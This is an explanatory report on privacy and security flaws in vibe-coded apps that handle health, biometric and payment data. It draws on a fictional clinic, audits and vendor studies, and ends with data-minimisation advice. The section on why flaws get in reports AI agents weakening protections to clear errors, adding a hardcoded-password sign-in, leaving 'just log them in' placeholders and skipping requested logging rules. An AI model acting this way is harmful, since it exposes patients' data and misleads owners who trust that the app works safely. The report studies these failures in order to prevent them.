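# Privacy and security risks when AI-generated code handles personal, health, biometric or financial data

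## What AI-generated code is and what data it can put at risk

AI-generated code is code that a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, writes wholly or mostly from instructions in ordinary language. Until recently, nearly everyone who produced code this way was a programmer. By 2026, people with no programming experience were also building and publishing complete applications, some of which hold medical notes, face photographs, identity documents or payment details.

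### From suggestions to software nobody has read

The amount of human involvement in AI code generation varies widely. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) sets out six levels, according to what the person still has to approve. At level 0 the tool completes the line a programmer is typing, and the programmer accepts or rejects each suggestion. At level 1 the programmer asks for a fragment and decides whether to copy it in, and at level 2 the tool edits several files and displays the changes for approval. At level 3 the tool starts running commands itself, so a flaw can reach the developer's machine and any service connected to it. At level 4 the person reviews only the finished result, which may be an app that is already live. At level 5 the system starts maintenance work unprompted, within a policy somebody has set.

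People working at the upper levels mostly use two kinds of product, coding agents and app builders. A coding agent, such as Claude Code or Devin, writes, runs and changes code across a whole project on its own. An app builder, such as Lovable, Replit, Base44 or Grok Build, is an online service that generates an application from a description and can publish it. Jha and colleagues stress that their levels describe a way of working, so the same agent is at level 2 when its user approves every change and at level 4 when it runs unattended. Someone who can't read code can barely work at level 2, because approving changes they can't read is effectively the same as working at level 4.

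Most people call this vibe coding. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined the term in February 2025 for a style of programming in which one could "forget that the code even exists". Karpathy accepted every change unread, pasted error messages back in without comment, and thought the method fine for throwaway weekend projects. By March, Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI tools, was complaining that people applied the term to any code written with AI help. The literature review *Vibe Coding in Software Development* (2026) treats vibe coding as a spectrum, from almost no checking to structured testing and human review. Fowler (2026), in *Vibe Coding*, wants to keep the narrow meaning and call the reviewed kind "agentic programming", because the two differ in their consequences. Fowler's narrow meaning is the useful one for anyone worried about data. In this sense, vibe coding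 means describing software to an AI and accepting the result with little or no reading of the code.

When a programmer writes or reviews an application, at least one person has the chance to notice if the code controlling who may open a patient's file is missing. Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, argue that the loss of this human review is the real break with earlier AI-assisted programming. A model that fills in one function works inside a structure that people designed, but a model that builds the whole application also determines the structure, including which parts of the application trust which, and often no one examines those choices.

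App builders also remove some less obvious checks. *Vibe coding for clinicians* (Ong, Livingstone and colleagues, 2026) compares the main ways a doctor can make software. With a chatbot, the doctor has to copy the code out and find somewhere to run it. An app builder combines the editor, the conversation and the running application, and also sets up hosting and the database, which makes it the easiest route for a beginner. Beginners used to need help with those setup steps from somebody who knew about servers, and that person might have asked what the app was for.

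Code that nobody has read can still be good. Willison (2026), in *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I’d like*, expects a good agent to get a routine piece of database code right, and admits to no longer reviewing every line even in serious work. Willison compares this to relying on another team's software inside a large company, but notes that an AI tool, unlike a team, has no reputation to lose. The old outward signs of quality don't help much either. In half an hour, Willison can now produce a project with a hundred commits (saved changes), neat documentation and thorough tests that looks the same as one somebody cared about for months.

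The person who vibe-codes an app usually doesn't know whether it is safe and can't easily tell by looking. This hardly matters for a private tool. Willison's rule is that a bug that hurts only its author is the author's business, but software built for other people handles their information. Fowler similarly would limit vibe-coded software to its author and a few collaborators who understand the risk.

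### One patient's record in a clinic's booking app

A fictional physiotherapy clinic with 2,000 patients wants online booking. Its manager, who has never programmed, describes the app to an AI app builder over a weekend, and by Monday everything works. Patients can book and pay by card, and therapists keep their medical notes in the app. At check-in, the receptionist photographs each new patient's face so that staff can match people to records.

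Ong and colleagues offer a way to judge what the manager has built, sorting vibe-coded medical tools into three tiers by audience and use. One of their examples in the lowest tier is a calculator that counts the weeks between two eye injections. A clinician made it in under fifteen minutes, and it holds no patient data. The clinic's app belongs in the top tier, which covers anything that patients use directly or that handles identifiable data. For that tier, Ong and colleagues call for formal validation and institutional review before any real use, and strongly recommend a professional developer. But both tools feel the same to make. A small private clinic may also lack the governance team that a hospital framework tends to rely on for the review.

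Now suppose one of the 2,000, a woman recovering from knee surgery, books an appointment.

Her phone's browser downloads the booking page, along with the code that makes it work. This visible part of an application is called the front end, and everything in it reaches every visitor's device, including material that never appears on the screen. KIberblick's *Grok Build* (2026), a German news report on apps made with Grok, mentions a time-tracking app whose script contained the plain-text passwords of its 18 accounts, so anyone who loaded the page received them.

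She fills in her name, phone number, date of birth and "knee, six weeks after surgery", and the browser sends this to the *server*, a computer that runs the part of the application visitors never see (the back end). The server, or the database behind it, should check what each user is allowed to do, because visitors can alter whatever runs on their own devices. Deng and colleagues found a healthcare provider's live platform where those checks had failed, exposing a large amount of customer information to outsiders. Another flaw on the platform would have let an attacker take full control of the back end.

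The server stores her details as one of 2,000 rows in a *database* table. Her therapist's notes go into another table, linked to her row. In some applications the browser queries the database almost directly, so protection depends on row-level security, which is a set of rules that decide who may read or change each record. Deng and colleagues cite an official 2025 vulnerability record on sites built with Lovable, where these rules were so weak that people could access users' data without signing in.

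Applications usually keep images such as her check-in photo in *file storage*, because databases are poorly suited to storing them, and put only the file's address in the patient's row. The photo then needs its own protection. Even if a clinic secures its database perfectly, its 2,000 patient photos could still be at addresses that anyone can open.

The clinic's system sends some of her data to *outside services*. A payment company handles the card, and a messaging company sends a reminder about Tuesday's appointment. Both receive information about her, and even the reminder reveals that she is seeing a physiotherapist. To use these services, the server presents a *secret key*, a password-like code that lets one program use another service and must never reach a visitor's browser. WeLiveSecurity's *Is that new (vibe coded) app safe?*, an advice article from the security company ESET, lists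 keys left in an app's code first among common mistakes, because an outsider who extracts one may get into the back end and the user data there. A stolen database key may open every patient's record, rather than the one record that a stolen patient password opens.

### Signing in and being allowed

Two checks protect the record along the way. Authentication checks who a user is, and authorization checks what that user may see or change. A hotel receptionist authenticates a guest by looking at their passport, then authorizes them by issuing a card that opens room 214 and the gym but not room 215. If every card opened every room, careful passport checks would not keep guests out of each other's rooms.

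Software can easily give logged-in users too much access. OWASP's *Authorization Cheat Sheet*, guidance from a non-profit that publishes security advice for developers, warns that a user with a valid username and password is often not authorized to do everything the system can technically do. In the clinic's app, a patient should see only her own appointments. The receptionist needs the calendar but probably not the therapists' notes.

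The security firm Claroc found the same gap in November 2026 while testing apps it had made with Grok. According to Radar Digital's *Grok* (2026), one app was meant for a team, but a Google account without permission to use it could view, change and delete the records. This was a single test on the firm's own app, so it doesn't establish how often this happens, but it does show how a sign-in step can give a false sense of safety. The manager can see a login screen but not a missing authorization check, and may conclude that the app is safe after signing in as a test patient and finding only that patient's bookings.

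### What different data costs the person it describes

If the clinic's records got out, the patients would suffer in quite different ways depending on which part it was.

| Data in the clinic's app | What an outsider could do with it | Can the patient undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Card details | Make fraudulent payments | Mostly: the bank cancels the card and issues another |
| Password | Open this account, and others with the same password | Yes, once she knows about it |
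| Name, phone number, date of birth | Impersonate her, or write a convincing scam message | In part: she can change her number, not her birthday |
| Face photo | Identify her elsewhere, or try to pass as her in a face check | No |
| Medical notes | Embarrass, blackmail or discriminate against her | No |

In the findings of its biometric privacy law, the Illinois General Assembly (2008) reasoned that a person can change a compromised social security number but has no recourse once a biometric is compromised, because it is biologically unique to that person. Social security numbers are hard to change in practice, but the contrast holds. An ordinary photo is less dangerous than a face scan made for identification, though software can turn a photo into a scan, and most people already have many photos online. The clinic adds the link between a face, a name and a course of treatment.

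A leaked diagnosis cannot be reissued, and the harm it can do depends on who reads it, such as an employer, an insurer or a former partner. Physiotherapy notes can also be sensitive, because they can record falls, a workplace injury claim or the after-effects of an assault. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) reports worse examples from apps that the Israeli security firm Red Access found open to the public. The exposed data included conversations with patients at a long-term care facility for children and a hospital's summaries of conversations between doctors and patients. Other apps held business information, such as a Brazilian bank's internal finances. Exposing that kind of information harms the firm first, and then clients who never chose the software.

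Claroc's uninvited account could change and delete records as well as read them. A wrong weight limit in a therapist's note could harm the woman who had knee surgery more than a stranger learning about the operation.

### Exposure, breach and where the fault lies

An exposure means outsiders could read data, whether or not anyone did. A breach means data was accessed, disclosed, altered or lost without authorization. News stories tend to call both leaks. Some definitions of a breach are stricter, and laws vary. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, an annual study of security incidents, counts an incident as a breach only when there is confirmed disclosure to an unauthorized party, "not just potential exposure".

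App builders point to this difference. When Axios asked about the Red Access findings, a Base44 spokesperson replied that a publicly accessible app is no more evidence of a breach than a public web page is. That is a fair use of the word "breach", and many open apps are meant to be public. Claroc found 35,578 Grok apps that anyone could use without signing in. Most were games, calculators and similar apps, but Claroc estimated that 650 to 800 contained private information.

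If a patient's notes are in an exposed app, the app's owner may have no record of who visited, so "no evidence of a breach" can mean only that nobody kept logs. Axios reporters confirmed several of the exposures by viewing the apps, which is arguably disclosure to an unauthorized party, though a harmless one.

Reports also do not distinguish between three causes. The first is a flaw in the code the AI wrote, such as a missing authorization check. The second is an unsafe default, where the platform leaves an app open unless the owner changes the setting. The third is human error, such as making an app public and forgetting what is in it. WeLiveSecurity's list of common vibe-coding mistakes includes both public-by-default settings and keys left in the code, although only the keys are a fault in the program.

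Deng and colleagues traced each flaw in their audit back to the change that introduced it and kept only those the AI had written, so their results leave out cases where an owner picked the wrong sharing option. Red Access and Claroc looked for apps that were open to the public, and an open app may have sound code. The two kinds of finding measure different things and are not directly comparable.

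It is hard to tell whether a default setting or a user's mistake exposed an app's data, and the companies have an interest in the answer. In Claroc's paid Grok account, the option "Anyone with the link" was already selected when the researchers came to publish. SpaceXSI, the company behind Grok, responded that creators must take several deliberate steps before anything goes public. Claroc agreed that publishing is the user's decision but still objected to the preselected setting. Replit's chief executive told Axios that users choose whether an app is public and can change it with one click, and Base44 said that the owners of two of the apps in question had made them public on purpose. But a manager who deliberately clicks "publish" probably doesn't mean to show strangers 2,000 medical records. Claroc has the stronger argument, because the platform's makers know what the option does and a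 beginner often won't.

People would still make errors even if the defaults were perfect. Verizon has found miscellaneous errors among the top patterns behind healthcare breaches in every year it has tracked them, and it calls staff mistakes and misconfigurations a chronic source. These errors were common long before app builders existed, when the people making them were mostly trained.

At the fictional clinic, any of the three could expose the same notes to a stranger. The AI may have left out the check that stops one signed-in patient from opening another's record. The publishing page may have listed the open link first. Or the manager may have shared the app with everyone so that a colleague could test it, and never changed the setting back. Asking the AI to rewrite the code would fix only the missing check. If the manager switched to an invitation-only link but the check was still missing,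 each of the 2,000 invited patients could read the others' notes.

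## How often AI-generated apps are insecure, and why

Deng and colleagues' audit of live vibe-coded apps is probably the most careful so far. They found at least one exploitable flaw in 182 of the 200 apps (91%). How meaningful that figure is depends on how they chose the apps and what they counted as a flaw.

### An audit of 200 live apps

Apps don't come labelled as vibe-coded, so the researchers looked for traces that the tools leave behind. Claude Code leaves a settings folder in a project, and Lovable puts its name in a web page's hidden description. The researchers searched for these traces on GitHub, a site where programmers store and publish code, and found 74,800 projects. They removed those that were very small, very large, barely documented or only tutorials, which left 38,078. They then kept only the 9,041 apps in which the AI made the first change, made at least 90% of all saved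 changes, and wrote at least 90% of the lines.

The typical app in this collection had about 8,000 lines of code, and its first and last changes were just over eight days apart, which left little time for anyone to read the code. About 96% were web apps, and 984 of those were running at a public address. The researchers picked 200 of these at random.

The researchers then ran four AI audits on each of the 200 apps, pairing two coding agents (Claude Code and GitHub Copilot) with two sets of security instructions. The audits produced 11,150 reports, many describing the same flaw in different words. Merging duplicates and dropping flaws that AI hadn't introduced left 2,125 candidates. Another AI agent traced each candidate through the code and tried a harmless test on the live app, which cut the list to 1,287. Finally, two of the researchers with security expertise independently reviewed the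 code and live site for each remaining candidate. They kept only the flaws both judged exploitable, which left 1,186.

The two human reviewers rejected only about 8% of the candidates that reached them, so the AI stages passed on few false alarms. The researchers describe no human check of the 838 candidates that the AI agent had discarded, so the real total may be somewhat higher. As a test for missed flaws, two outside security researchers audited 20 of the projects without seeing the earlier results, and everything they found was already on the list. With no misses in 20 projects, a standard rule of thumb (three divided by the number of projects) puts the true miss rate below 15% with 95% confidence. The method also caught 95.7% of the known flaws in Juice Shop, a deliberately insecure practice app.

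The 200 projects were drawn at random from the 984, so chance alone could shift the 91% by only about four points. The bigger doubt is whether the 984 represent apps like the clinic manager's. All are open-source projects on GitHub with some documentation and a trace of Claude Code or Lovable, and the manager's booking app would probably never have turned up in that search. The study can't show whether apps like it are more or less secure than the projects sampled. People who publish documented code may know more about programming than the manager does and so make fewer mistakes, or they may be sharing experiments that nobody depends on and so take less care.

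Apps with flaws had a median of six. The reviewers rated 65.77% of all the flaws critical (18.47%) or high (47.30%) in severity, and fewer than one in ten low.

The most common kind of flaw was broken access control, which covers missing or faulty authorization checks. It affected 64% of the 200 apps and accounted for 339 of the 1,186 flaws. About three quarters of the access-control flaws were in the back end. Injection, where an app treats text that a visitor typed as a command, affected 54% of the apps, and authentication failures affected 51.5%.

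Even the 15 smallest apps, with up to 5,000 lines of code, averaged about two security flaws each, compared with more than twelve for apps above 20,000 lines. The small apps had more flaws per thousand lines, at 0.85 compared with 0.22.

### Why the flaws get in

For every flaw, two researchers read the code, its change history and any comments the AI had left in it. Each labelled how the flaw had come about, without using a fixed list, and they then merged their labels into eight failure modes with three underlying causes. A "memory defect" means the AI lost track of a security task, an "objective defect" means it put a working app ahead of a safe one, and a "knowledge defect" means the AI or the user didn't recognise what safety required.

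| Cause | Failure mode | What goes wrong | Share of the 1,186 flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Incomplete change propagation | The AI adds a protection in one place and misses the others | 9.3% |
| Memory | Forgotten obligations | A security task marked "to do" never gets done | 4.2% |
| Objective | Demo-oriented design | The AI designs the app for a quick demonstration | 14.7% |
| Objective | Function-fix side effects | The AI clears an error by weakening a protection | 8.4% |
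| Knowledge | Hidden security rules | Nobody states a necessary rule, and the AI doesn't supply it | 55.5% |
| Knowledge | User-dependent security | The AI leaves a safety step to a user who doesn't know about it | 6.1% |
| Knowledge | Hallucination | The AI relies on a technical feature that doesn't exist | 1.1% |
| Knowledge | Insecure instructions | The instructions themselves ask for something unsafe | 0.8% |

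One published example of a forgotten obligation is a sign-in page. The AI wrote code that looked up the user by email address, and left a comment to add the password check once the database could store passwords and, until then, "just log them in". Nobody added the check, and the app went live letting people sign in without a password. Forgotten obligations are rare, but the reviewers rated 90% of them high or critical severity.

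Incomplete propagation, where the AI adds a security check to some functions but not others, is harder to spot because part of the app is protected. In one case the AI wrote a proper check for a new group of functions but left 11 older functions without it. A manager who tested the new feature would have seen the check working.

The objective defects come from the way people vibe-code. Sometimes a user pastes in an error message caused by a security protection that is working correctly. One agent responded to a sign-in problem by adding a second way to sign in, with a password written into the code. The user sees that the error is gone and moves on.

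More than half of the flaws break "hidden security rules", such as scrambling passwords before storing them or checking permissions on the server rather than in the visitor's browser. A clinic manager might ask for a page where patients can see their appointments and never add "only their own", because a human assistant wouldn't need to be told. In the user-dependent cases, the AI leaves a security step to the user and assumes the user knows to take it. One app saved its database, with names, email addresses and scrambled passwords, to backup files that the owner was expected to keep out of the published code, but the owner uploaded them to a public GitHub page.

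The researchers inferred these shares from what was left in the code, without seeing most of the conversations behind it. They could count an insecure instruction only when somebody had saved it in the project, as with one set of notes telling the AI to hide a secret key with a Caesar cipher, which only shifts each character by a place or two. An unsafe request made in a chat would leave no such record, and the researchers would probably have classified the resulting flaw under hidden rules, so the 0.8% for insecure instructions is likely too low. The main finding still holds because the gap, 658 flaws against 9, is so large. In a later experiment, several changes of prompt, tool and model made such flaws rarer, but none eliminated them.

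### What security companies have counted

Escape, a company that sells security scanners, ran a much wider and shallower survey. The survey's size is cited as both 5,600 and 14,600. According to Escape's *Methodology*, the first is the number of web applications and the second is the number of "assets", which also includes some 6,500 hosts (the machines or addresses behind the apps), 1,280 data interfaces and 1,103 descriptions of how data is laid out. The company found more than 2,000 flaws, more than 400 exposed secret keys, and 175 cases of exposed personal data, including medical records and bank account numbers.

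Escape tested the apps from outside, mostly without signing in, and used only read-only tests that would not disturb a live service, so it calls its results a lower bound. For legal and ethical reasons, it excluded any site it could identify as related to health or education, but it still found medical records. Most of the apps came from Lovable, largely from a public directory where people advertise what they have built, so the survey provides little evidence about Base44 or about apps that their owners never promoted.

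Escape's account of its method does not include the share of apps that had a flaw, and that share can't be calculated from its total of 2,000 flaws in 5,600 apps because one app may have several. Andrei's *I Scanned 100 Vibe-Coded Apps for Security. I Found 318 Vulnerabilities* describes an automated scan of 100 public GitHub projects and reports that 65% had security issues and 58% had a critical one. The 58% figure is inconsistent with the post's statement that 70% of the apps lacked one particular protection, whose absence it rates as critical.

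In a more controlled test in December 2025, Tenzai, another security company, gave five coding agents (Cursor, Claude Code, Codex, Replit and Devin) identical instructions for the same three web apps, for a total of 15. The instructions described the features and technology in detail but gave no security guidance. Tenzai searched the apps for flaws with scanning software and AI agents, and people verified every finding. Its summary for AppSec Day Israel (2026), a security conference, gives a total of 70 flaws, while SecurityWeek's *Vibe Coding Tested* gives 69.

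The agents did well at avoiding flaws that have a standard defence. None of the 15 apps had an exploitable SQL injection flaw, in which text typed into a form becomes part of a database command. They also had no exploitable cross-site scripting flaws, in which text from one visitor runs as code in another visitor's browser.

The agents did badly where safety depends on what the particular app is for. When the instructions didn't say that an order had to be for a positive number of items, four of the five agents accepted negative orders. All five left a hole in one feature that let outsiders make the server contact addresses they chose. Almost nothing limited password attempts. Authorization broke down as the rules got more complicated, even though Tenzai had written those rules into its instructions clearly and in detail. Stating a rule helps, but an agent can still get it wrong, so hidden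 security rules don't fully explain the failures.

Tenzai had hoped to name the safest tool, but its researcher Ori David said there wasn't really a winner, as Holmes and McLaughlin report in *Anthropic and OpenAI’s Coding Tools Produce Websites with Security Flaws*. A larger academic experiment also found no clear winner. In *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, Andročec (2026) had Claude Code and Codex each build 100 web apps from plain descriptions that didn't mention security. Scanners reported an average of about 20 problems per app for both tools. Nobody confirmed that any of these was exploitable, and many were missing settings rather than directly exploitable flaws. Andročec warns that only the differences between groups are meaningful in such data, not the absolute counts.

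Side by side, the four counts are wildly different.

| Who counted | What they examined | What counted as a flaw | Flaws per app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escape | 5,600 live apps, from outside | High-confidence results of a read-only scan | About 0.4 |
| Tenzai | 15 apps built for the test | A finding that people had verified | Nearly 5 |
| Deng and colleagues | Code and live sites of 200 apps | Two reviewers agreed that it was exploitable | About 6 |
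| Andročec | 200 apps built for the test | Scanner reports, minus likely false alarms | About 20 |

Most of this fifty-fold range comes from differences in method. Someone who reads the code finds flaws that an outsider can't see, and a scanner that reports every missing setting finds even more. A headline count of flaws in AI-built apps means little unless readers also know who looked for them and how. But the studies found similar kinds of flaws. Missing or broken permission checks top the list in Deng and colleagues' study, were among the most common problems in Tenzai's, and account for much of what Escape could reach without signing in.

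Injection flaws affected 54% of the apps on GitHub, but none of Tenzai's apps had either of the two best-known forms. Tenzai's description suggests that the ready-made web page components its agents used prevented these flaws, even though the agents often failed to clean up what visitors typed. Tenzai also chose the technology, whereas an ordinary user takes whatever the AI picks and may then spend a week asking for changes.

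### Whether newer models write safer code

Veracode, which sells tools for finding flaws in code, has been running the same test on new models since 2025. The test, described in its *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update*, consists of 80 small tasks. In each, a model completes one function (a self-contained piece of a program) from a comment describing what the function should do. The instructions don't mention security. Every task has a safe and an unsafe solution that both work, and Veracode's own scanner decides whether the model's answer is safe. The tasks cover four programming languages and four kinds of flaw.

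The average pass rate in Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report*, published in July, is 56%, up from 55% a year earlier. Over the same period, the models went from good to nearly perfect at writing code without syntax errors. The best model in the 2026 ranking, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, passed 68% of the tasks, below the 72% that Veracode (2025) reported for GPT-5 Mini. Model size made no real difference, and neither did specialisation, with programming models averaging 51% and general ones 52%. Models that reason through a problem before answering did slightly better than those that don't, at 56% against 51%.

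This is decent evidence that more capable models don't automatically write safer code. It is weaker evidence about the clinic's app, for three reasons. The average combines two flaws that models usually avoid (83% pass on SQL injection, 87% on weak encryption) with two that they usually commit (15% on cross-site scripting, 12% on a flaw that lets visitors plant false entries in an app's logs). It also includes Java, which has a pass rate of only 30% but is rarely used for vibe-coded web apps. And none of the four flaws is a missing permission check, the most common problem in the audit of live apps, so a model could score 100% and still write an app that lets patients read each other's notes.

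Veracode also tested models on their own, without agents, extra tools or human reviewers, according to its press release, *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026). An agent building a whole app usually relies on components with built-in protections, which is probably why models did so badly on cross-site scripting in Veracode's test while no such flaws appeared in Tenzai's. Invicti, another vendor, had AI models generate 20,000 complete apps. Its study, *Security issues in vibe-coded web applications* (2025), reports that overall security was improving compared with the early days of AI code, although several weaknesses remained very common. Both companies could be right, Veracode about individual functions and Invicti about whole apps. The July ranking predates the models released in autumn 2026, so it is unclear whether results have stayed flat.

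### Compared with what?

People write insecure software too. None of the counts so far includes a matched group of human-written apps, so they can't show that AI made security worse. Deng and colleagues cite an OWASP figure of 3.74% for applications with broken access control, compared with 64% in their own sample. They warn against comparing the two directly because they come from different kinds of apps and different ways of looking for flaws. The counts of 0.4 and 20 flaws per app above suggest that a difference in method can produce most of a gap that size.

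Several studies from the second half of 2026 do compare AI code with human code, and they don't agree.

Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, followed 182 open-source projects for a year and ran scanners on every change. Per line of code, changes by AI agents introduced 1.14 times as many security findings as changes by people, and 1.51 times as many serious ones. Some of the "human" changes surely had unrecorded AI help, so the true gap may be wider. Projects that accepted more changes without any review also had to rework their AI code more, relative to their human code, by about 6% for every ten percentage points. This is a correlation across projects, but it is the closest these studies come to measuring the effect of vibe coding's lack of review.

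*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) found suspicious security patterns in 2.9% of the changes AI agents proposed to popular GitHub projects, against 4.6% of those proposed by people. Claude Code was an exception at 9.5%, though its changes were also about eight times larger than those of the other groups, which made a pattern more likely to appear. Agents were less likely to write passwords and keys into the code. The data end in July 2025. More importantly, Kraishan searched the added lines for eight kinds of risky text, a method that cannot detect a missing permission check.

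Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026), in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, had AI models write new versions of 787,562 human-written functions from their descriptions. The AI versions had more security problems, and more severe ones, in Python and Java. In C, where programmers manage memory by hand, the human code had more of the high-severity problems. AI functions were about half as long as human ones, and the researchers suspect that much of the missing code was error handling and input checks. Most of the models tested are now old. In a small trial, the newer Claude Opus 4.8 still produced code with security findings on about a third of 600 tasks, but those tasks came from a set chosen for being difficult.

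On bugs in general rather than security, *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) gives agents a slight edge over people.

AI code appears to be about as risky as human code in established projects with their own rules and experienced maintainers, though the better-matched evidence suggests it may be somewhat riskier. But someone vibe-coding a booking app has no maintainers and may be overconfident. Andročec cites an experiment by Perry and colleagues in which people using an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to believe it was secure.

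Even a perfect comparison between AI and human programmers might not help the clinic much, because without the app builder it would have bought a booking system or kept using a paper diary and a spreadsheet. None of these studies compared vibe-coded apps with those alternatives. A commercial system comes with a contract and a vendor that has a security team, but it is also a bigger target, because one flaw can expose thousands of clinics at once.

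The auditors rated a flaw critical based on how easily someone could exploit it and how much damage would follow, but they did not find out whether anyone had exploited it. Escape's 175 cases of exposed personal data come closest to real harm, though they are not known breaches. Deng and colleagues do not report how many of their 200 apps held real people's records, and the 91% figure counts an abandoned demo with no users the same as a healthcare provider's live platform.

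## Deciding what data the app may collect and which laws apply

Whether a flaw in an app can hurt anyone depends on what data the app collects, which the owner decides before the AI writes any code. For example, if a clinic chooses not to take photographs, a flaw in its app cannot expose any.

Deciding properly what data to collect takes perhaps an hour and no technical skill. The owner lists every field (each separate piece of information the app will store) and its purpose, drops the fields that have none, sets a deletion date for the rest, and names every outside company that will receive any of the data. Privacy specialists use the term data minimisation for collecting and keeping only the data that a stated purpose requires.

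### The clinic's 20 fields

Suppose the first version of the fictional clinic's app stores 20 fields for each patient: name, phone number, email, password, date of birth, gender, home address, occupation, an emergency contact's name and phone number, face photo, appointment time, therapist, reason for the visit, therapist's notes, a medical history form, card number, expiry date, security code, and whether the patient has paid. The manager asked for some of these, and the AI added others because booking forms often have them.

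According to heise online's *Online doctor’s appointments*, a report on guidance from Germany's data protection authorities, booking an appointment requires hardly any data, but some booking systems request access to patients' master data, the standing file that a practice keeps on each person.

The clinic can stop collecting 11 of its 20 fields. It reaches patients by phone, so it needs neither email nor home address. Therapists ask about gender, occupation and medical history in person and write down whatever affects the treatment. Emergency contacts never agreed to be in the database. The payment company already has the card details, so the clinic's own copy of the number, expiry date and security code only saves patients some typing. The receptionist can match patients to their records by asking for a name and date of birth instead of using a face photo.

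The manager keeps nine fields and narrows one of them. Instead of typing "knee, six weeks after surgery", the patient picks "first visit" or "follow-up", which is enough to book a slot of the right length. The manager also adds a tenth field that the AI left out, a log of who opened each record. Without it, the clinic could not tell whether an exposure had become a breach.

| Field | What it is for | When the clinic deletes it |
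|---|---|---|
| Name, date of birth | Finding the right record at check-in | With the notes |
| Phone number, password | Signing in, reminders, cancellations | A year after the last visit |
| Appointment time, therapist, type of visit | Running the calendar | A year after the visit |
| Therapist's notes | Treatment, and the legal record of it | When the legal retention period ends |
| Whether the patient has paid | Refunds and accounts | When tax rules allow |
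| Log of who opened the record | Investigating misuse | After two years |

These periods are examples, and those for notes and accounts vary by country. Deletion also has to cover the backups, or a former patient's notes will remain in old copies of the database.

Halving the number of fields doesn't halve the possible harm, because the app still holds the therapist's notes. The manager could keep the notes on paper or in a commercial records system and use the AI-built app only for bookings. A stranger who got into the app would then learn who sees a physiotherapist and when, which is still sensitive, but not why.

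### Everyone else who receives the data

The clinic's first version sends data to five outside companies. Three are the payment company, the messaging company and the hosting company, which holds the whole database. The other two provide services that the AI added without the manager asking. One counts visitors, and the other collects error reports, which can include whatever a patient was typing when the app crashed. Nobody at the clinic needs either service, so removing them leaves three companies.

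For each of the three companies, the manager records what data it receives, why, where it stores the data and what contract covers it. Making this record can also help the clinic send less data. For example, a reminder can give the time of the appointment without mentioning the patient's knee, though the clinic still needs a contract with the messaging company.

App owners often don't know what user data their app collects and shares. *What's on Your Mind?* (2026), a study of 25 mental health apps, found that 24 contained at least one tracker (a component that reports on users to another company) that the app's privacy policy didn't name. One app, Talkie, had 21 trackers and disclosed none. Fourteen of the policies mentioned that outside AI companies process users' data, but nine of those used only generic wording such as "AI Services". The study suggests that developers may be using ready-made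 components without checking what they send. These apps weren't built by AI, but AI app builders also assemble software from ready-made components, and an owner who never reads the code is even less likely to notice.

### Why generated code takes more than its owner asked for

A program that collects too much data is usually easier to write. Fetching a patient's whole record takes less code than picking out the three fields that a page displays. Writing everything to a log, the file where a program notes its activity, makes errors easier to trace. Deleting old records takes extra work that users don't see.

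Language models learned from human-written code, which often does a poor job of data minimisation. *Many a Little Makes a Mickle* (Liao and Xing, 2026) analysed 9,875 Android apps, focusing on those with at least ten million downloads. About 76% showed at least one sign of poor data minimisation, such as asking for a permission the app didn't need. Fewer than 6% contained explicit code for deleting old data.

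Liao and Xing asked three models and the coding tool Cursor to build apps from 30 plain descriptions that didn't mention privacy. Each tool's apps contained 46 to 59 risky practices in total. In 20 to 28 of these, the app left the phone's automatic backup unrestricted, and the rest came to about one per app. No tool mishandled fingerprints or face data, probably because nearly everyone uses Android's built-in check, which never gives the app the raw data.

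When Liao and Xing added their own privacy guidelines to the instructions, the count fell to zero for every tool. This is encouraging but partly circular, because the guidelines covered the same ten situations that the test checked. It shows that models can follow a privacy checklist when given the right one.

*Can AI Write Compliant Code, and to What Extent?* (2026), a test by the compliance company Vanta, used newer models. Three versions of Claude wrote code for four jobs, including accepting uploaded files along with each person's name and email address. When the prompt didn't mention security, the upload code from the two older models met 50% of the checks, and the newest model's met 75%. Neither older model included a plan for deleting the files, and one wrote a page that gave every stored name and email address to anyone who requested the page.

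Adding one sentence saying the data was sensitive and fell under SOC 2 (a standard that auditors use to judge how a company protects information) raised the upload scores to between 92% and 100%. Vanta ran each case only once, so the exact percentages are uncertain, though a jump that large is unlikely to be due to chance. SOC 2 is also not a privacy law, and Vanta left out its privacy criteria, such as notice and consent, because it judged that a single file of code cannot satisfy them.

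The evidence on logging is mixed. None of Vanta's six upload programs wrote anyone's email address to a log, although the researchers had expected about even odds of finding one. Ouatiti, Sayagh and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Log Like Humans?*, compared changes by coding agents and by people in 81 established projects. In most of the projects, the agents changed logging less often than people did, but where both added log entries, the agents added 30% more per thousand lines of code. The agents also failed to follow 67% of constructive requests about logging. The study didn't look at whether the entries held personal data, but that failure rate is a reason to read the logs rather than trust that an agent followed instructions about them.

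Professional programmers do badly at this too. In *Sorry for bugging you so much*, Horstmann, Hong and colleagues (2025) gave 30 of them a prototype health app with appointments and medical records, much like the clinic's. Three of the tasks had privacy requirements that were easy to miss. Deleting a user meant removing their data from the backups as well, a search tool would show every doctor every patient unless the programmer restricted it, and an advertising email needed the recipients' consent. Of the 90 solutions, 79 did not comply with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Reminding the programmers about privacy, or giving them an expert to consult, helped only slightly.

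A one-sentence prompt helped Vanta's models much more than a reminder helped these programmers, but the tasks were different. Vanta mostly checked for standard protections, which a model can add when prompted. But the clinic has to decide whether a doctor should be able to search other doctors' patients, because that depends on what the search is for.

None of these studies had a lawyer check a complete AI-built app against a privacy law, so they don't show how many such apps comply. Given their findings, though, it is risky to assume that an app complies because the AI wrote it competently.

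### A practice that built its own patient system

The blog post *An AI Vibe Coding Horror Story* (Brunner, 2026) describes a visit to a medical practice where someone had watched a video about building software with AI. The practice had used a coding agent to make its own patient management system, moved all its existing patient data into it and put the system on the internet. The system also recorded consultations and sent the audio to two AI services, which wrote summaries.

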